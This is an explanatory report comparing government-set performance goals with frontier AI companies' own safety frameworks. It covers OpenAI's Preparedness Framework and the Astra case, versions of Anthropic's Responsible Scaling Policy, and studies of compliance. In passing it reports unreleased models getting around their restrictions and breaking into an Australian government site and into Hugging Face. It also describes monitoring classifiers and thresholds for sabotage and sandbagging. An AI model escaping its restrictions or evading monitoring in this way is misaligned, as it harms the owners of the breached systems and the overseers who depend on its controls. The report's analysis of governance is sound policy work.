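# State-set performance goals and company-written safety frameworks for frontier AI

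## How do state-set safety goals differ from company-written safety frameworks?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier system as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing systems. Because that standard shifts whenever a better model appears, lawmakers have used a numerical threshold instead, usually the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26, as do several US state laws. Schuett and colleagues accept such a threshold only as a first filter, because computation is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a rough proxy for risk.

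Only a few companies build frontier AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the best known, and by July 2026 the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were catching up with them, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

The harms at issue are severe. A model with expert knowledge of biology might help someone make a weapon that they could not have made alone. A model good at finding software flaws might break into banks or power grids, or help a person do it. Developers might also lose control of a model, meaning that it acts outside their instructions and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. Cyberattack and loss of control have already occurred together on a small scale. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model in training got around its restrictions and broke into a part of an Australian government health statistics site that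 held private files. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the company told the government in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

Much of the argument about these dangers is over who decides how much protection is enough. Under a company framework, the AI developer decides, and publishes a document stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of dangerous ability. Capability thresholds are the levels at which stronger safeguards, such as access limits, monitoring or protection against theft, are supposed to apply. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, gave the general pattern: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published such a framework by December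 2025.

When the state sets a performance goal, it specifies an outcome that a developer must achieve or avoid and lets the developer choose the measures. The developer documents its protections and has to defend them before someone with the power to reject them.

Both arrangements have current backers. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House safety accord that carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Seven weeks later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations favoring the opposite approach. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) states, "The state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". Company heads also disagree with each other. TechCentral reports that Demis Hassabis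 of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body backed by Washington, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

### Means or ends, one pathway or the whole problem

A useful way to sort safety rules comes from outside AI, in the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). For this report, a US expert committee compared pipeline regulation in the United States and Canada, and offshore oil and gas regulation in the United States and the North Sea. The committee found the usual labels for rules so inconsistent that it made its own.

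The chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* draws two distinctions between rules. The first is whether a rule requires a means, such as a type of valve or a schedule of equipment inspections, or an end. An end is an outcome the firm must reach or avoid, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions. The second is whether the rule addresses a single contributor or pathway to harm (a micro rule) or the whole problem (a macro rule). American car regulation has both micro and macro rules. Hundreds of separate standards cover lights, brakes, stability and other individual factors in crashes. For fuel economy, regulators set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leave weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer.

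Two distinctions give four kinds of rule, and all four can address the same hazard, such as the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Schuett and colleagues note that a thief who copies them can get round the model's protections and use its abilities for a fraction of the training cost. The rules below are invented examples that consider only theft.

| | Means | Ends |
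|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Keep the weights on machines from which nobody can copy a file without a second employee's approval. | A hired team of attackers, starting with one ordinary employee's login, must fail to copy the weights in 30 days of trying. |
| **Macro** | Work out the ways in which someone could steal the weights, write a security plan, carry it out, and revise it every year. | Do not let anyone steal the weights. If someone does, the developer pays a penalty. |

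What counts as macro depends on the problem one starts from. For an official concerned about biological weapons, theft is one of several pathways, so even the bottom row would be micro.

An inspector could check the two-person rule in an afternoon. But a thief may come in another way, and the rule stays on the books after someone invents a better lock. The attack test leaves the developer free to use any lock it likes. Its weakness lies in the test itself, since a company can prepare for the one attack it knows is coming and neglect the rest. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a set of slides for pipeline regulators, lists this "teaching to the test" among the drawbacks of micro-ends rules. (Cary Coglianese is a law professor who sat on the committee.)

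The duty to plan suits hazards that differ from site to site, where operators know things that regulators don't. It also requires more expertise from the regulator than it may seem to, because its staff must be able to tell a serious security plan from a superficial one. The National Academies committee warned that management rules will produce disappointing results where the regulator lacks that ability.

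The remaining option is a rule that simply forbids companies to lose the weights. It directly addresses the outcome that matters, but it is enforced only after a theft. Firms may discount the penalty because they believe a theft will never happen, or because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. A fine also does not recover the stolen copies. For catastrophic harm, the committee thought that liability after the fact could be unacceptable as the only control.

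A company framework might address the same hazard with a clause like this one, which is again invented: "If our tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, we will protect its weights to a level we consider sufficient against organised criminals before we release it." *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having this general shape, with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security. The clause includes both a goal (keeping criminals out) and a promise about the means. The developer has chosen which capability matters, which attackers to guard against, and how much protection is sufficient.

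A framework that a company publishes voluntarily also fits none of the four cells, because the National Academies committee uses "regulation" only for binding commands, which excludes voluntary guidelines and statements of aspiration. If a legislature requires developers to write a framework and follow it, that requirement is a macro-means rule, but the company still decides what the framework says.

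### What "performance-based" can mean

People who ask for "performance-based" regulation may want quite different things. In the National Academies committee's scheme, the label corresponds to two types of rule. Some people use it for micro-ends rules, which require a firm to reach a specified output, and others use it for macro-means rules, which require a firm to run a management system.

The committee regards the second use as a mistake. It thinks both kinds of rule get the same name because both let a firm choose its own equipment and routines. But a management rule does not require a particular result. A pipeline company could analyse its risks, write a plan, follow it, and still have a disastrous leak without breaking the rule. Such a rule is rather prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since officials dictate how the firm must run itself.

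Performance standards, broad principles and management-based regulation differ in what would settle a dispute over compliance. A performance standard is a performance goal precise enough that someone can measure whether a firm has met it, such as an emissions limit. If the firm and the inspector disagree, a measurement settles the dispute. A broad principle may also state a goal, but it leaves the meaning open, so a regulator or court has to decide what the words require in each case. Schuett and colleagues give the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". American workplace law has long had something similar in the duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its risks, plan and document its own controls, and keep them under review. The inspector looks for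 the analysis, the plan, and signs that staff act on it.

How precise a rule is doesn't depend on whether it prescribes means or ends, though discussions of AI rules often confuse the two distinctions. Schuett and colleagues place principles and rules on a spectrum of specificity, and a principle can prescribe either means or ends. Their most abstract version of a testing duty, that companies must use adequate methods to examine the properties of their systems, is a principle about means. The fuel economy average, by contrast, prescribes an end, with a numerical target for the problem as a whole. Regulators can set that target because cars burn fuel every day. Catastrophes are rare, and no regulator can wait for enough of them to calculate an average.

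A safety goal for rare disasters has to rest largely on prediction. Two of the differences Coglianese lists among ends-based rules are therefore relevant here, namely whether officials measure performance or predict it, and whether the regulator or the firm carries the burden of proof. He also cautions that an ends-based rule gives a firm no more freedom than a means-based one when there is only one way to reach the end. For example, if disconnecting the machines from the internet were the only way to keep a foreign intelligence service away from the model weights, a rule requiring the firm to keep spies out would amount to a rule requiring it to disconnect the machines.

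The state-set arrangement for frontier AI combines two kinds of regulation. The state sets a goal for the whole problem, and the developer must document and justify its own means of meeting it. The developer can justify them with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The National Academies committee classifies safety case regulation as macro-means, which seems right if the firm only has to prepare the case. An official who reads the case can then ask whether the developer wrote a plan and followed it. A state-set goal also lets the official tell the developer that the plan is not good enough, even if it is followed faithfully.

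The same distinction applies to outside audits. A compliance audit checks whether a firm did what a rule or its own framework requires, while an adequacy audit checks whether the firm's measures are good enough to meet a safety goal. A company with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance audit every year. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a bill with a related distinction, between standards for meeting legal requirements and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceed them. The two distinctions are not identical, because a system can far exceed a low minimum and still fall short of a safety goal.

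Schuett and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should be allowed to choose how to meet safety goals because expertise on frontier AI sat mostly inside the companies, safety practices were still immature, and regulators were better placed to judge what a company does than to write detailed instructions for it. They also assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they wanted close oversight alongside this freedom. They advised starting mostly with principles, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards specific rules over time. They acknowledged that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

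Weight security is a partial exception, by their own account. National security agencies know more than many AI companies about how foreign states carry out theft, and some of that knowledge is classified. Regulators who draw on what these agencies know may be able to write fairly specific requirements. The right division of labour between regulators and companies can therefore differ by hazard, even within a single company.

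### Who sets, chooses, judges and enforces

Four questions separate the arrangements. Who sets the goal? Who chooses the measures? Who judges whether they are good enough? What follows from failure?

| | State-set performance goal | Company framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal?** | A legislature or regulator | The developer |
| **Who chooses the measures?** | The developer, which must document and defend them | The developer |
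| **Who judges?** | A regulator, with the help of adequacy audits | The developer, sometimes with an auditor it has picked |
| **What follows from failure?** | Orders to change the measures, penalties, or a halt | Whatever the developer has promised, and damage to its reputation |

The developer chooses the measures in both columns, so the complaint that government will dictate engineering details to AI companies has little force against a performance goal, though it is fair against micro-means rules. The columns differ in the other rows, which determine leverage, the practical ability of someone outside the company to obtain evidence, force a change or impose a penalty.

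The table shows pure types, but real regimes mix them. The National Academies committee found regulators using every design in the scheme across its case studies. Coglianese reports that the North Sea regimes had about as many rules as the American ones, despite a different emphasis. For AI security alone, RAND outlines four compliance models: standards that government enforces, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help.

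Existing American arrangements for frontier AI mostly start from company-written frameworks and add some features of state-set goals. The White House accord has signatories hire an outside auditor, but each company chooses its own. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke its public promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The company still writes the goal under this law, but the state has taken over part of the enforcement, since its attorney general can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance, according to the Governor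 of California (2025).

Newsom's November 2026 recommendations, which are not law, would give state officials more control. Officials would set standards, license the auditors and perhaps assign them to companies, and could order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal proposal from the advocacy group ARI, would keep the published company framework as the main document and have a regulator set the minimum standards it must meet.

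Australia's plan does not yet fit clearly into either category. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that frontier AI companies would have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and publish their own frameworks, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify which companies and models would be covered. There is no draft bill yet. Depending on the drafting, "manage serious risks" could become a goal that the regulator defines and enforces, or a duty on each company to write its own.

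## How does a company-written safety framework work?

Under a company-written framework, the developer chooses which dangers to track, defines a capability threshold for each, tests its models, and matches safeguards to the results. Someone inside the company then decides whether to proceed with the model, and the company publishes its findings.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023 and called on other developers to adopt similar policies.

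Governments then encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further protection. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

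### One threshold, from definition to decision

OpenAI's rules on cybersecurity make a good example, because in 2026 a model called Astra went through every step.

A company first chooses which dangers to track. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI studies five other areas without setting thresholds for them, including models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that copy themselves. It moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025.

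TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this approach covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The study areas partly address this objection, since OpenAI can promote one of them later. Until it does, a bad result in that area doesn't trigger any of the framework's required safeguards.

Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical model could open up new ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

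The next step is testing. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. In early August 2026, it concluded from Astra's preliminary test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous without waiting for proof, but there was also no published score that would have settled whether Astra had reached Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that the document gave no details of the tests.

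The safeguards depend on the level. At High, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also do so during development. The requirements also differ by danger. According to AI Lab Watch's reading, a High rating in cybersecurity requires protection against theft, measures against misuse by customers, and probably measures against misbehaviour by the model when OpenAI uses it widely in-house. A High rating in self-improvement requires only protection against theft.

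AI Lab Watch also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI strengthened its controls while developing its Astra model. Help Net Security lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and additional monitoring, and reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the monitoring uses classifiers to check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing cost.

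The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, first reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It then recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It reports that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and describes the safeguards for release.

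The whole sequence depends on the developer's estimate of what a model can do. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards do not start. During a test in July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated its capabilities.

### Anthropic's two columns

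Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used to tie each capability threshold to protections that Anthropic had to have in place before it went further. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced most of these requirements with a table. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry column on its own. The version described here is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

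| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic science education make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, known as ASL-3, which include filters on requests, access controls and security | A strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
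| Stand in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage in a sensitive setting where people rely on it | Describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
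| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour, and report on the results | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

In the first row, the columns nearly match because Anthropic expects to satisfy the industry recommendation as well. They differ much more in the last row. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe RAND's Level 4 as security that would stop a state from stealing the weights. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for the industry but promises only research projects that might lead to better security. The industry recommendation also requires controls on insiders, including the company's chief executive.

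Anthropic's table has no row for cybersecurity. A model like Astra could therefore reach the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework without crossing any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment and included radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals, but suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

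The research threshold shows how much can depend on a definition. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate for reasons plausibly related to automation. Suppose an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

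Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. For example, if progress would have halved without AI and AI doubles it again, the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic says it chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

The previous policy had a lower threshold for AI research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case showing how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic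 dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. The timing doesn't prove why, and Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable models. But Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave a related reason for the overhaul, which was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures.

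The policy has also become less specific over time. The first version set how much computing power staff should use to draw out a model's abilities in tests. Version 2.0 replaced this with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers. For more capable future models, version 3 calls for a "strong argument" in place of a list of controls, which Anthropic now considers too rigid. For now, Anthropic judges whether its own arguments are strong enough. Schuett and colleagues recommended that regulators move the other way, from general to specific, and Anthropic hopes that its own recommendations will become more specific again.

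### Reports, roadmap and reviewers

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the looser commitments. One, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe the dangers and protections in each report, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. It also has to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. Williams and Freund think these reports are a real gain because no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way.

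The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and the behaviour of models. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and promises to report whether it meets them, but they are not hard commitments. One goal was to launch research projects on unusual ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the projects, so it marked the goal as achieved and set more detailed goals. Outsiders can check whether a project has been launched, but a launch is little evidence that the project will work.

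Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the published version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. They see almost everything and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their verdict before acting.

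About once a year, another outside party conducts a compliance audit, checking whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes" from this audit. The review of Risk Reports is closer to an adequacy audit because it covers the quality of the reasoning and the overall level of risk. Williams and Freund note that the conditions for this review are narrow and conclude that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework".

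### The dropped pause and the clauses on rivals

The biggest change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risks acceptable. It now argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, Anthropic says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

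Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. They imagine that Anthropic cannot protect a model well enough and has three choices. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an exception already in the policy, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think is the best choice. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

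Even so, they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public attention and perhaps government action. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will probably attract less. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

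Competition explains why a company might refuse to promise a long unilateral pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few smaller promises that wouldn't let a reckless rival take the lead. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as a minimum budget or staff for the roadmap's goals, or board approval for models above a certain level.

They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic itself writes in the policy that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. Such a system would be close to the state-set arrangement. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

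Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that has crossed the research threshold.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
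- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

These promises do not apply in a close race if even one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the clauses do not cover, but it doesn't commit to one. It separately promises a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar or lower cost, though it might not delay a release to do so.

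OpenAI's clause on rivals allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose a competitor released a model that could help beginners make a known biological weapon, with no filters. OpenAI could then remove some of its own filters, as long as it met those conditions. Anthropic plans to keep its current protections regardless. But if the competitor's model had also crossed the research threshold, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would no longer apply, because not all of its competitors would be careful. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser rules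 only in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's promises had therefore always been conditional, but the new policy starts from weaker protections that Anthropic may raise, rather than strong ones that it could lower.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI no longer thinks the document, most of which dates from December 2023, fits the systems it is building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra as signs of growing risk.

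OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes parts of its current thinking. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise these practices.

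OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with safety reviews between them. During research, OpenAI focuses on keeping the model inside an isolated environment. Before and during internal use, it tests whether the model follows its instructions and monitors what the model does. For public release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

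The staged approach addresses a weakness in the High threshold, which requires safeguards against severe harm only before deployment. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model. Requiring a safety case for training would also stop work until someone has made the argument, whereas a threshold lets work continue unless a test result stops it. But the change could make less difference than it seems if OpenAI also judges the argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models and systems.

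### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The thresholds differ widely across the frameworks these companies published in 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. When a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before an external launch.

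Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to scenarios in which a model could contribute to them. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta can't reduce the risk enough, it stops development. If the model would help significantly but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta doesn't release it. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what other tools people already have, so a competitor's careless release could also affect whether Meta's model meets it.

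xAI's framework from August 2025 has unusually precise criteria. On one test of whether models lie under pressure, the company accepts a rate of dishonesty below one in two. Anyone with access to the model and the test could check that figure, which makes it closer to a performance standard than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But a model that lied in 49 of 100 answers would pass. A company can write a goal that is perfectly measurable and still much too weak.

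### Who can approve an exception or change the text

OpenAI's leadership can go ahead against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by the board's committee. The group also has to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means in each case, so a lenient reading can have the same effect as an exception without anyone requesting one.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does as a result. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear. The board and the trust receive the Risk Report after those two have approved it. Approval by the board and the trust is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks rivals already pose.

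The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves them and must consult the trust, but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic must publish a new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore not learn of a change until it applies.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revisions strengthened outside control, such as the April 2026 change that gave the trust its powers over external review. Others narrowed protections, as in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. That may well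 be right, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree before the change took effect.

Both companies also have separate documents for their legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its document, which applies the relevant parts of that framework to legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the document at least once a year, and executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes.

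## Have AI companies kept to the frameworks they wrote?

A company can follow its framework and still put people in danger, because the text may be vague or may not cover the moment when the danger arises. There are therefore three separate questions: whether an outsider could tell if a company had broken its framework, whether the company has done what it promised, and whether the framework has kept the risk low. Researchers have examined the wording of frameworks closely, but compliance less so. Most of the evidence about the risk comes from what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

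### How much a framework commits a company to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a permissive one ("we may consider").

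Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, has a fairly specific definition of severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm and doesn't attach a probability. If OpenAI released a model that it thought had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster on this scale, critics would struggle to show that it had broken its framework. AI Lab Watch similarly noted that the framework doesn't specify a level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

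Procedural promises are easier to check. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promises an external audit every year, and an outsider could find out whether one took place. Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary", which seems too loose a promise to break. None of the companies committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

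A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could do much better without new science. That seems mostly right, since each of these promises already appears in at least one company's framework, though no company has tried to keep all of them at once.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn points for a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever cross it. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed the results, so no area has two independent sets of scores to compare. The scorers worked at SaferAI and disclose that it had helped write G42's framework, which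 came third. The scores also predate the February 2026 overhaul of Anthropic's framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and much broader. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had reviewers grade nine companies on matters ranging from current harms to governance. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Grades for safety frameworks, a category with only four indicators, ran from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

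### Promises to the White House, and missing documents

The best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary safety promises concerns eight commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023, before most of them had frameworks. Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights, and reporting what the models can and cannot do.

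Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the remaining cases with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

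A zero in this study doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. It means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept it. The difference matters most for weight security, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored nothing, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its locks. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, it cannot exceed 21%, so the lower figure is the plausible one.)

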